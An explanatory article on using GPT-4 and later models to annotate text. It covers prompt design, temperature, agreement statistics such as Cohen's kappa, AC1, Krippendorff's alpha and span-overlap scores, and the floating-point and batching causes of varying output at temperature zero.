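# GPT-4 as a linguistic annotator: repeatability at temperature zero, output-format failures and agreement with human annotators

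## How GPT-4 is used to annotate text

Annotation means assigning categories to texts, or to parts of texts, according to written guidelines. A sociologist may want to label every article in a newspaper archive by topic, while a linguist may want to find every apology in a set of recorded conversations and mark the words that give the reason for it. Trained people used to do most of this by hand, which was slow. *Assessing the potential of LLM-assisted annotation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites two linguists, Fuoli and Hommerberg, who needed about an hour per 1,000 words even with a fairly simple scheme.

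GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a large language model, a program that continues text. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI trained it to predict the next piece of text in a document and then adjusted it with human feedback; the report gives no details of its size or architecture. Such a program can also label text, because if the input ends with a request for a label, a likely continuation is a label. Researchers began using GPT-4 this way within weeks of its release. Newer models have since far surpassed it, so its scores do not describe current systems, but the procedure and the difficulties of measuring how well it works are still much the same.

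Annotation tasks come in two main kinds. In a classification task, the annotator assigns one or more labels from a fixed list to each item supplied. In a span task, the annotator finds the relevant stretches of text and then labels them.

### A classification task from start to finish

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) goes step by step through a classification task in which a model scores how specific university students' study goals are. The example uses a small open model, Llama 3 8B, but the steps are the same with GPT-4. A simple scripted chatbot had asked the students to set a study goal for the coming week. One student began, "I would like to catch up on my geography reading."

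The guidelines come first, here as a rubric with three scores. A goal scores 0 if it is very broad and has no details, 1 if it has some description but still contains vague terms, and 2 if no vague term remains unexplained. Human experts scored the conversations, and their scores serve as the reference labels, which many papers call the gold standard.

The researcher then writes a prompt, the text that goes to the model. It usually consists of a system prompt, which holds the standing instructions, such as the task and the scale, and a user prompt, which holds the item. Here the item is the whole conversation, not just the opening sentence, because the student later named the reading and proposed counting the pages written each day.

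The model replied to this conversation with a short essay that discussed the goal, the added details, the measure of progress and the weekly plan, and ended with a score of 1. For statistical analysis, a researcher needs that score as a number in a column, so a program has to extract it from the text. Across many replies, the same score may appear as a numeral, as the word "two" or inside a sentence, and the program has to handle every variant. Fang and colleagues therefore recommend structured output, in which the researcher specifies the fields of the reply in advance. Here, the fields were a whole number for the score and text for the reasoning. The geography conversation again received a 1 in this format.

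The last step is to compare the model's labels with the reference labels. Across ten conversations, the model's score for the goal matched the experts' score in three and was exactly one point too high in the other seven. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.222, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha does not measure whether the errors all run in the same direction, as they did here. The likely cause is that this early prompt gave the scale, from 0 to 2, but left out the rubric. In one case the model justified a 2 by calling the goal "specific, measurable, and actionable", although it was supposed to score only specificity.

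After revising the prompt several times, Fang and colleagues reached an alpha of 0.894. Such gains may be overstated, because a prompt tends to score better on the items it was tuned on than on new ones. The guide therefore advises setting aside 20–30% of the labelled items for a single final test.

### A span task

Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to tag the words and phrases that make up an apology. Their material was 5,539 extracts of 20 tokens, each containing the word "sorry", from a corpus of informal British conversation. The codebook had five tags. APOLOGISING marks the word that performs the apology, REASON marks what the speaker is apologising for, and the other three mark the person apologising, the person receiving the apology and any intensifying word. A "sorry" should not be tagged if the speaker is expressing sympathy at bad news or reporting someone else's apology.

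In one extract a speaker wishes someone a happy birthday and adds "sorry I missed it". GPT-4 returned the extract with the tags written into it:

`<APOLOGISING> sorry </APOLOGISING> <REASON> I missed it </REASON>`

A program can recover the spans by searching for the opening and closing tags, provided the tags are correctly paired and the model has copied the speaker's words unchanged. Tagging spans can go wrong in more ways than classification. In one extract, GPT-4 failed to tag "I forgot your birthday". In another, it tagged "I'm just trying to make it nice for you" as a reason when there was none. A model can also find the right passage but start or end the tagged span at the wrong word.

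Comparison with human annotators is less straightforward too. Yu and colleagues had one of their team, the assessor, check both GPT-4's tags and a human coder's tags against the codebook. *Can LLMs Simulate L2-English Dialogue* (2025) describes a lighter check. GPT-4o, a later model in the family, marked linguistic features such as reference words ("he", "she") in dialogues, and the researchers stored the results as JSON, a text format with named fields. Three doctoral students then judged a random 15% of the annotated dialogues and found 84.1% of the annotations correct. This is quicker than annotating the same dialogues afresh, but the judges see the model's answer before they form their own, so they may accept a span they would not have marked themselves. The 84.1% is therefore an approval rate, not a measure of agreement with independent human labels.

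### Zero-shot and few-shot prompting

The early prompt for the study goals contained only instructions, whereas the apology prompt also contained ten correctly tagged extracts. The usual terms for this difference come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on the earlier model GPT-3. In zero-shot prompting, the model receives an instruction in ordinary language and no worked examples. One-shot prompting adds one example, and few-shot prompting adds several. The paper typically used 10 to 100, as many as would fit into the text that the model could process at once.

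A zero-shot prompt for apologies might consist of an instruction to annotate the apology in "sorry, could you close the door?" A few-shot prompt would first give two or three similar utterances, each followed by its tagged version. These examples show the exact format of the answer and where the category begins and ends, which a definition often leaves open. They become part of the text that the model continues and do not change its weights.

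The choice of examples is therefore part of the annotation method. Yu and colleagues added examples wherever the chatbot kept making the same mistake, and found that it marked reasons better once the examples containing a REASON came at the beginning of the prompt. If a study reports "few-shot GPT-4" without printing its examples, readers lack information they need to repeat it.

### Tokens, logits and temperature

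A language model produces its answer one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and 100 words of English make roughly 120 to 150 tokens. At each step the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more probable. In the notation of Fang and colleagues, the logit of token *i* is $y_i = \mathbf{w}_i^{\top}\mathbf{h}$, where $\mathbf{h}$ is a long list of features computed from the text so far and $\mathbf{w}_i$ is a list of weights learned for that token.

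The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give it in the form that includes the temperature *T*:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{y_j/T}}$$

Suppose that only two labels are possible, "specific" with a logit of 2.0 and "vague" with a logit of 1.0. The formula then reduces to

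$$P(\text{specific}) = \frac{e^{2/T}}{e^{2/T}+e^{1/T}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1/T}}$$

At temperature 1 this gives "specific" a probability of 0.73. If the program draws each label at random with these probabilities, two runs on the same item will agree about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). At temperature 0.2 the probability of "specific" rises to 0.993, and two runs agree about 98.7% of the time. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability approaches 1. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software takes the token with the highest logit instead.

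Researchers who want stable labels set the temperature to 0. In theory, the same prompt should then always produce the same output, but Atil and colleagues found that it often does not, even with GPT-4o. The related settings top-k and top-p limit sampling to the most probable tokens, and a seed fixes the starting point of the random number generator.

Temperature never changes the order of the labels. If the correct label in the example were "vague", the model would give the wrong answer 99.3% of the time at temperature 0.2, compared with 73% at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature makes the model output its most probable label more consistently, whether that label is right or wrong.

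### Four questions about the output

Studies of GPT-4 as an annotator often draw conclusions about several properties from a single figure. It helps to consider separately whether the output is repeatable, whether it is usable, whether it agrees with human annotators, and whether it is correct.

Researchers can measure repeatability without human labels because it involves only the model's outputs. The result depends on whether they compare labels or exact wording. Atil and colleagues point out that "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" are different strings with the same answer, so a model may give the same label on every run but word it differently each time.

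An output is usable if the analysis program can process it as specified. A score of 3 on a scale from 0 to 2 is unusable, and so is an opening tag without a closing tag. Unusable outputs also affect every other figure, because a researcher who drops them without reporting it computes agreement only on the items where the model followed the format.

Most studies report the model's agreement with human annotators, often as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance. A model can be repeatable without agreeing with people. In five of the ten study-goal conversations, the model gave a 2 where the experts gave a 1. If it returned those five 2s on every run, it would be entirely repeatable but no closer to the experts. Full agreement is not a sensible target where people disagree with each other. In the study-goal project, four annotators with PhD-level expertise had reached an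 agreement above 0.85 in a pilot, so the model had a clear standard to match. For hate speech, competent readers often disagree, so there may be no single set of labels to match.

Correctness is the hardest of the four to establish, because the reference labels can themselves be wrong. The human coder in the apology study once tagged the word "sorry" as the reason for the apology, so a model that tagged that extract correctly would have disagreed with the coder. A model and a coder can also misread an extract in the same way, and their agreement then counts in the model's favour. Agreement is good evidence of correctness only to the extent that there are independent reasons to trust the human labels, such as clear guidelines, expert coders and a review of the disputed cases.

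### What the name "GPT-4" covers

"GPT-4" in a paper's title may refer to any of several models. OpenAI released dated versions, and most of their identifiers contain the month and day.

| Name | Main dated versions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | gpt-4-0314, gpt-4-0613 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2023–2024) | gpt-4-1106-preview, gpt-4-0125-preview, gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | gpt-4o-2024-05-13, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, gpt-4o-2024-11-20 |

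The plain name "gpt-4" was an alias for the latest version. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced that programs using this alias would move from the March version to the June version on June 27, 2023. A team that labelled half of its texts the day before and half the day after would have used two models under one name. OpenAI conceded that a newer version might perform worse on some tasks, so it offered the dated names and promised not to make changes that affect their output.

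How researchers access the model also matters. They normally use an API, which lets their own program send prompts and set the temperature. ITPro's *GPT-4 API is now generally available to paying customers* (2023) dates general access for existing paying customers to July 6, 2023, so some of the earliest studies used chat products instead, including Microsoft's Bing chatbot. *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone* (Morris, 2023) reports that Bing had already been running an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks when OpenAI announced the model. Yu and colleagues collected their annotations through Bing between April 11 and April 28, 2023, in its "precise" mode, a product setting that doesn't state a temperature. Their study therefore measured GPT-4 together with whatever Microsoft had added to it, including content filters that kept Bing from reproducing extracts with offensive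 words.

Microsoft also sold GPT-4 to businesses through its cloud service Azure. *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* lists separate retirement dates for the dated versions offered there. A study should therefore name the version, the provider and the dates of its runs. This is especially important now that OpenAI has shut down the 2023 versions and nobody can rerun the old prompts on them through its standard API. OpenAI also plans to shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, and recommends GPT-6 series models instead.

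Newer models may not agree with human annotators more closely than GPT-4 did. In *PragReST* (2026), three people and several models sorted the same incorrect answers into types of error in understanding what a speaker means. The kappa between pairs of people ranged from 0.551 to 0.707. Average kappa with the three people was 0.614 for the small GPT-4.1-mini, 0.586 for GPT-4.1 and 0.548 for the much newer GPT-5.5. These differences are modest and come from a single labelling scheme, so they do not establish that newer models annotate worse, but they suggest that agreement with human annotators need not rise with general ability and that a team changing models has to measure it again.

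## How agreement between annotators is calculated

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. This share is hard to compare between studies, because annotators who labelled at random would also agree some of the time. With two equally likely labels they would agree on half of the items, and with three on a third, as Artstein and Poesio point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008). Chance agreement is higher when some labels are much more common than others. If 95% of the utterances in a set of dialogues are statements and 5% are requests for information, two annotators who guessed in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of them.

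### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen published what is now the standard correction in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960). Let $p_o$ be the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance alone would produce. Two annotators can exceed chance by at most $1 - p_e$. Kappa is the share of that possible improvement that they achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

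A chance-corrected agreement coefficient equals 1 when the annotators agree on every item, is 0 when they agree exactly as often as expected by chance, and is negative when they agree less often than that.

Cohen estimated $p_e$ from how often each annotator used each label. If the two had labelled independently of each other, the probability that both chose label *k* would be the product of their two rates for it. Adding up these products over all labels gives

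$$p_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

Suppose that a person and GPT-4 each judge which utterances contain an apology in two sets of 100. Every utterance in the "sorry" set contains that word, so apologies are common. The random set is sampled from a whole corpus of conversation, so apologies are rare.

| | "Sorry" set | Random set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 40 | 2 |
| Both say no | 45 | 83 |
| Only the person says yes | 10 | 8 |
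| Only GPT-4 says yes | 5 | 7 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% |

In the "sorry" set, the person found an apology in 50 utterances and GPT-4 in 45:

$$p_e = 0.50 \times 0.45 + 0.50 \times 0.55 = 0.50, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.70$$

In the random set, the person found ten apologies and GPT-4 nine:

$$p_e = 0.10 \times 0.09 + 0.90 \times 0.91 = 0.828, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.828}{1 - 0.828} \approx 0.13$$

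### When one label is rare

The drop from 0.70 to 0.13 at the same raw agreement illustrates the prevalence problem. When nearly all items belong to one category, chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements bring raw agreement close to it.

Artstein and Poesio think the low value is justified. An annotator who answers "no" almost without reading will agree with a careful colleague on most of the random set, so evidence that two annotators can tell the categories apart has to come from the rare category. They show that when the rare category and the disagreements are both small, kappa is close to the proportion of items one annotator put in the rare category that the other also put there. In the random set, GPT-4 found two of the person's ten apologies. A linguist who wants to collect apologies would learn more from the kappa of 0.13 than from the 85% agreement.

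*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example of the opposite case, with two raters and 125 people. Both raters found a trait in 118 people, they disagreed about seven, and they never agreed that anyone lacked it. Raw agreement is 94.4%, but Scott's pi is −0.03. Scott's pi is an older relative of kappa that computes chance agreement from the two raters' pooled labels. Gwet considers such a result plainly wrong and attributes it to how these coefficients estimate chance agreement.

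The argument assumes that each rater is equally accurate on both categories and that the raters' errors are independent. Raw agreement then doesn't depend on how common the trait is, but kappa does. If two raters are each right 95% of the time, Gwet's formula gives a kappa of 0.81 when half of the cases have the trait and 0.25 when only 2% do. Kappa falls toward 0 as the trait becomes very rare or nearly universal.

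Gwet's alternative, AC1, keeps the form of kappa and changes $p_e$. It starts from the premise that annotators guess on only some of the items and know the answer on the rest. Agreement by chance can then occur only where at least one of them guesses. With two labels, Gwet takes a guess to produce agreement half the time. The share of guesses is unknown, so Gwet approximates it by how evenly the labels are spread, using $4\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average rate of "yes" across both annotators. This quantity is 1 when the labels split evenly and 0 when every label is the same. Multiplying by one half gives

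$$p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

For the "sorry" set, $\pi$ is 0.475, $p_e$ is 0.499 and AC1 is 0.70, the same as kappa. For the random set, $\pi$ is 0.095, $p_e$ is 0.172 and AC1 is 0.82.

AC1 assumes that lopsided labels are a sign of competent annotators. That may be reasonable for trained clinicians, but it is much less safe for a model whose competence is in question, because a model can also produce lopsided labels by answering "no" to nearly everything. If GPT-4 had found no apologies in the random set, it would still have agreed with the person on 90 utterances, giving a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.89. Reports of a high AC1 for a rare category should therefore include the full table of counts.

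Published AC1 values also need checking. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (Hou, 2024) compared GPT-4 with two linguistics graduate students on whether 400 tweets were toxic, and reported both kappa and AC1 to avoid the prevalence problem. GPT-4 and the second student agreed on 89.5% of the tweets, with a reported kappa of 0.610 and AC1 of 0.609. The second figure can't be Gwet's AC1. With two labels, AC1's chance agreement, $2\pi(1-\pi)$, is never more than 0.5, so AC1 is never less than $2p_o - 1$, which here is 0.79. The published AC1 figures fit Scott's pi instead. The true AC1 is about 0.86, so the choice of coefficient does make a difference to these data, although the published figures suggest otherwise.

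### More annotators and ordered labels

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators. For larger groups many studies use Fleiss's kappa, which counts agreeing pairs. If three people label an utterance and two of them say "apology", one of the three possible pairs agrees, so agreement on that utterance is one third. With *n* items, *r* annotators per item and $r_{ik}$ annotators choosing label *k* for item *i*, the two ingredients are

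$$p_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_k \frac{r_{ik}(r_{ik}-1)}{r(r-1)}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k \hat{p}_k^{\,2}$$

where $\hat{p}_k$ is the share of all labels that are *k*. Because $p_e$ comes from the pooled labels, the coefficient is really an extension of Scott's pi. Artstein and Poesio blame Fleiss's choice of name for much later confusion about which "kappa" a study has computed.

Fleiss's kappa is a poor way to assess a model if the researcher simply adds the model to a group of human annotators. With three people and GPT-4, three of the six pairs of annotators are purely human, so good agreement among the people can hide poor agreement with GPT-4.

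Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between labels that different annotators gave to the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance between any two labels in the whole data set. The researcher chooses the distance. For unordered categories, the distance is 0 for identical labels and 1 for different ones, which makes alpha almost the same as Fleiss's kappa, apart from a correction for small samples. For numerical scores, it is usually the squared difference. Alpha also allows for missing labels, which is useful when each annotator has seen only part of the material.

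The choice of distance can decide the result, as the ten study-goal conversations of Fang and colleagues show. The following scores fit the published counts and reproduce the alpha of 0.222:

| Experts' score | Model's score | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

With squared distances, $D_o$ is 0.7, because the two scores differ by one point in seven of the ten conversations. The average squared distance between any two of the 20 scores is 0.9, so alpha is $1 - 0.7/0.9 = 0.222$, and the model looks slightly better than chance. If every disagreement counts the same, alpha is −0.14, which looks worse than chance. Alpha is higher with squared distances because none of the disagreements is between a 0 and a 2.

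Weighted kappa applies the same idea to two annotators. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, attached a weight to each kind of disagreement, so that confusing neighbouring points on a scale can count less than confusing its two ends. The coefficient is again 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but expected disagreement is calculated from each annotator's own distribution of labels, as in ordinary kappa. For the ten conversations, unweighted kappa is −0.03, weights proportional to distance give 0.15, and weights proportional to squared distance give 0.36. Because the choice of weights changes the result this much, a weighted kappa is close to uninterpretable unless its weights are reported.

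Squared weighted kappa and alpha use the same distances, but kappa is also higher than alpha's 0.222 because the model was more lenient than the experts. The model gave a score of 2 seven times, and the experts gave it twice. Weighted kappa includes that difference in the disagreement expected by chance, so part of the model's bias drops out of the result. Alpha pools all the scores first, so it counts the bias in full. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooled coefficients such as alpha for judging whether a labelling procedure is reproducible, because systematic disagreement reduces reproducibility just as random disagreement does. They add that the gap is usually small, but it is large here because agreement is low and the bias all runs in one direction.

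Ten items are too few. In *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa and the C Ordinal Statistic*, Cicchetti and Fleiss used simulations to find how many cases the usual significance test for weighted kappa needs to be valid. The minimum ranged from 20 to 100, depending on the number of points on the scale.

### Kappa, accuracy and F1

Many GPT-4 studies report accuracy or F1 instead of kappa. These measures come from machine learning, where one set of labels is the answer key. Accuracy is the share of GPT-4's labels that match the key. Precision is the share of its "yes" labels that are right, and recall is the share of the true "yes" items that it found. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If *a* is the number of items that both sides label "yes", and *b* and *c* are the numbers that only one side does, then

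$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a + b + c}$$

In the "sorry" set, GPT-4's precision is 40/45, or 0.89, its recall is 40/50, or 0.80, and its F1 is 0.84.

Using GPT-4's labels as the reference instead of the human annotator's would swap precision and recall but leave accuracy, F1 and kappa unchanged. Accuracy and raw agreement are calculated the same way, but calling the result accuracy presupposes that the human was right in all 15 disputed cases. Kappa doesn't depend on that assumption, so it can't establish that either annotator was right. *Evaluating human versus machine learning performance in classifying research abstracts* measures accuracy with F1 and, separately, agreement among the classifiers with Fleiss's kappa.

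There is some dispute over whether kappa is suitable for comparing a person with a model. Hou notes that its designers had human annotators in mind and that applying it to a machine "may not be entirely apt", but uses it because no dedicated measure exists. The doubt has some basis, because annotation researchers normally use a coefficient of this kind to test their guidelines. If several people who have read the same instructions agree, other people with the same training will probably agree too. One person and one model are not a sample from any such group, so their kappa is a poor measure of how reproducible the guidelines are. Krippendorff's rules for reliability data, as Artstein and Poesio summarise them, also require annotators to work independently and to follow instructions fixed in advance. A researcher who has rewritten the prompt until GPT-4 matched the human labels has broken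 both conditions for those items.

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, argue for treating the model as a trained coder who follows a codebook and evaluating it with the same reliability statistics as human coders. There are practical reasons to do this. Human labels contain mistakes, so researchers can't assume that every disagreement with them is the model's error. Correcting for chance also shows when a model always picks the most common label. Kappa puts the model on the same scale as a second human annotator, while accuracy against an answer key does so only if a person is scored against that key too.

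The kappa formula works for any two columns of labels, so the objections concern what researchers can conclude from the result. A kappa between GPT-4 and a person measures how much their labels agree beyond chance. Readers still need precision and recall to find out what kind of errors GPT-4 makes.

### What counts as a good kappa

Researchers often describe kappa values using a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (1977). Values below 0 are "poor", those up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher is "almost perfect".

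Content analysts, who draw conclusions from coded texts, have much stricter conventions. Krippendorff initially advised treating values above 0.8 as good and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8, and computational linguists adopted this advice in the 1990s. He later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". The 0.70 for the "sorry" set is "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale, but it isn't good enough for any serious purpose by Krippendorff's later standard. Artstein and Poesio describe the choice of a threshold as "little more than a black art". Any fixed scale has a deeper problem, because kappa also varies with the prevalence of the categories and, for ordered labels, with the weights. The two raters in Gwet's model who were right 95% of the time would move from "almost perfect" to "fair" just because the trait became rarer.

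Agreement between people on the same items is a better yardstick. Hou's criteria split toxicity into two judgments, whether a tweet targets someone else and how aggressive it is (not at all, mildly or intensely). A tweet counts as toxic if it targets someone and is at least mildly aggressive. The two students and GPT-4 all worked from these criteria, with the following kappas and raw agreement:

| Judgment | Student 1 and student 2 | GPT-4 and student 1 | GPT-4 and student 2 |
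|---|---|---|---|
| Targets someone else | 0.59 (91.5%) | 0.34 (87.0%) | 0.56 (92.3%) |
| Level of aggression | 0.84 (90.8%) | 0.35 (62.5%) | 0.38 (66.5%) |
| Toxic | 0.75 (92.5%) | 0.53 (87.0%) | 0.61 (89.5%) |

On targets, GPT-4's kappa with the second student was 0.56, close to the 0.59 between the two students. Its kappa with the first student was only 0.34, so a study with one human annotator could have found GPT-4 either almost as good as a human or much worse, depending on which student it used. On aggression, the students agreed closely with each other, but GPT-4 agreed much less with either of them. Its kappa of 0.35 on aggression is nearly equal to the 0.34 on targets, but it is 0.49 below the agreement between the students, compared with 0.25 below for targets.

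A single kappa also comes from a limited sample, so it needs a confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data. Gwet credits Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969) with the usual formula for large samples. For the 100 utterances in the "sorry" set, this formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.56 to 0.84, from "moderate" to "almost perfect" agreement. For the random set, the interval is about −0.13 to 0.39. That set contains so few apologies that a couple of labels can change kappa substantially. If GPT-4 had identified two more of the ten apologies the person labelled, kappa would have risen from 0.13 to 0.31. For alpha, Krippendorff recommends bootstrapping, in which a program repeatedly samples the labelled items with replacement and recalculates the coefficient each time.

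Results for each category matter for a similar reason. In the random set, F1 is 0.92 for "no apology" and 0.21 for "apology", so an average of the two would not describe either category. Hou's figures are a milder example. The toxicity label requires only some aggression, so GPT-4 could do fairly well on it even though its three-level aggression scores often differed from the students'. A researcher who needed only the toxicity label might accept GPT-4, but it would not be adequate for studying how intense the abuse was.

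GPT-4 can score well in every category and still distort a study's results if its errors are uneven across the groups being compared. Camuffo and colleagues, drawing on work by Ludwig and others, warn that labels with 95% accuracy can bias a later statistical analysis when the errors vary with the variables under study. For example, if GPT-4 missed more apologies by teenagers than by older speakers, a corpus study would underestimate how often teenagers apologise compared with older speakers.

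### Agreement on spans

All the coefficients described so far require a fixed list of items that every annotator labels. A span task has no such list, because each annotator decides where the spans are and how many to mark. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) therefore rules out Cohen's kappa for comparing span annotations by people and models.

Kappa is difficult to apply to spans because it depends on the "both say no" count, which is arbitrary for spans. An extract of 20 tokens contains 210 possible spans, counting every combination of start and end point. Two annotators who each mark one of them have in some sense agreed to leave more than 200 unmarked, but nobody considers those spans one by one. If the other three counts of the "sorry" set stay fixed and the "both say no" count grows without limit, kappa rises from 0.70 towards 0.84, which is the F1 for "yes".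 F1 leaves out the "both say no" count, which is an advantage for spans. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a critical comparison of kappa-like measures, treats this omission as a basic difference between F1 and the other agreement statistics.

A researcher can turn spans into a fixed list of items by labelling each token as inside or outside a span, and then compute kappa over the tokens. But long spans then count for more than short ones, two adjacent spans look the same as one long span, and the prevalence problem returns because most tokens usually lie outside any span.

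The more common solution is to count overlap. Suppose that the text is "sorry I missed your birthday party last night". A person marks "I missed your birthday party" as the reason for the apology, and GPT-4 marks "missed your birthday party last night". The person's span has 28 characters including spaces, GPT-4's has 37, and they share 26. Under the definitions that Kasner and colleagues use, precision is the part of GPT-4's span that the person's span covers, and recall is the part of the person's span that GPT-4's covers:

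$$P = \frac{26}{37} \approx 0.70, \qquad R = \frac{26}{28} \approx 0.93, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = 0.80$$

When there are several spans, precision is averaged over all of GPT-4's spans and recall over all of the person's. If GPT-4 also marked a second reason that the person didn't mark, its precision would halve to 0.35 and F1 would fall to 0.51. In a stricter study that accepts only exact matches, the original pair of spans would score 0, although the two annotators found the same reason and disagreed only about where it starts or ends.

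Kasner and colleagues compute this score twice. The hard version counts an overlap only if both sides chose the same category, and the soft version ignores categories, so the gap between the two scores separates labelling errors from location errors. If GPT-4 had tagged its span as the person apologising instead of the reason, the soft F1 would still be 0.80 but the hard F1 would be 0.

Overlap F1 does not correct for chance, so an annotator who marks long stretches of text will match some of the right characters by chance. A near miss that shares no character with the right span scores 0, the same as a span at the other end of the document. Wrongly splitting a span can also raise the score. If GPT-4 split the reason into "missed your" and "birthday party", and the scoring program added up the overlaps, precision would be 1, recall 0.89 and F1 0.94. This F1 is higher than the 0.80 for the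 single span, although GPT-4 would have reported two reasons where the person saw one.

The gamma score, which Mathet and colleagues introduced in 2015, addresses these points. A program first looks for the best alignment between the two sets of spans, pairing each span with its most plausible counterpart or leaving it unpaired. It then computes the "disorder" of that alignment from the differences in position and category. Like alpha, gamma compares the observed value with the one expected by chance:

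$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disorder}}{\text{expected disorder}}$$

Gamma equals 1 for identical annotations and has no lower limit. A near miss can raise it even if the annotations don't overlap. But gamma is harder to interpret than F1 because its value depends on how the program weights differences in position against differences in category.

Gamma is also undefined when either annotator has marked nothing, which is often the correct response. A researcher who computes only gamma has to skip every such text, and so loses any evidence of whether GPT-4 leaves a text unmarked when it should. Kasner and colleagues therefore score these texts separately with $1/(1+m)$, where *m* is the number of spans the other annotator marked. The score is 1 if both mark nothing, and 0.25 if the person marks nothing and GPT-4 marks three spans.

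## Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

In *Why the API output is inconsistent*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that GPT-4 gave different answers from run to run when asked to multiply 123,432 by 4,234 at temperature 0. Another participant set the temperature just above 0 and made 20 runs, two of which gave a different product from the rest. The thread shows two of the answers, 523,091,488 and 523,014,288, but the correct product is 522,611,088. A third participant got the same output in all 50 runs.

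At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest logit, so a different output means that the logits have changed. One participant suspected that OpenAI replaced 0 with a small positive temperature. That might be true, but it would not explain why outputs also vary in open models, where anyone can check the sampling code.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a scale, much like scientific notation. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding the first 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The results of $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$ can therefore differ in floating-point arithmetic.

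The same thing happens in the formats that language models use. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a common 16-bit format. Adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in that order gives about 1.008, but adding the 1 before the 0.0027 gives exactly 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

Yuan and colleagues ran open models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and number of requests processed together. When one small reasoning model ran in BF16, its answers to more than 90% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark were not identical across the combinations. In FP32, this fell to 2.2%. FP32's higher precision makes the rounding errors smaller but does not remove them, and it roughly doubles memory use and running time.

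### How other users' requests change the order

A logit is a sum of thousands of products, and the model's layers compute many more sums before it. GPU programs called kernels compute these sums. To keep the GPU's many cores busy, a server processes requests from different users together in a batch. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums. A small batch has too few sums to occupy every core, so the kernel may split each sum across several cores and then combine the partial totals. Both methods are mathematically correct, but they add the numbers in different orders and so round differently.

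A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's result does not depend on the size of the batch. Many standard kernels are not batch-invariant. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) demonstrates this by multiplying a row of numbers by a matrix. The result when the row is alone differs from the result when it is the first of 2,048 rows, although each result is the same every time the program runs.

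A server with such kernels would return the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests again. But users cannot see or control the other requests in the batch. The number of these requests varies with server load, and the lab considers this the main reason nearly all commercial services give varying outputs at temperature 0.

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave two open models the same 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load and changed nothing else. The text changed on 790 problems for one model and 484 for the other, but the final answer changed on only 33 and 16, respectively.

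Xin and colleagues also describe how caching can cause variation. Servers often store the results of processing the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way, which changes how the additions are grouped. Annotation prompts usually repeat the same codebook, so the first item in a study and the hundredth may go through different calculations even when the server is handling few other requests.

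### Near ties between labels

These shifts are small, and most of them have no visible effect. Suppose that a model has to label a study goal "specific" or "vague", and that rounding lowers the logit for "specific" by 0.002:

| | Logit for "specific" | Logit for "vague" | Label at temperature 0 | Probability of "specific" at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie | 5.001 | 5.000 | specific | 50.025% |
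| Near tie, after the shift | 4.999 | 5.000 | vague | 49.975% |
| Clear lead | 5.001 | 3.000 | specific | 88.090% |
| Clear lead, after the shift | 4.999 | 3.000 | specific | 88.069% |

The probabilities barely change in either case. But at temperature 0 the most probable label is always chosen, however small the difference, so in the near tie this slight change switches the output to the other label. Setting the temperature to a tiny positive number would not help, because the order of the two labels has already reversed before the software applies the temperature.

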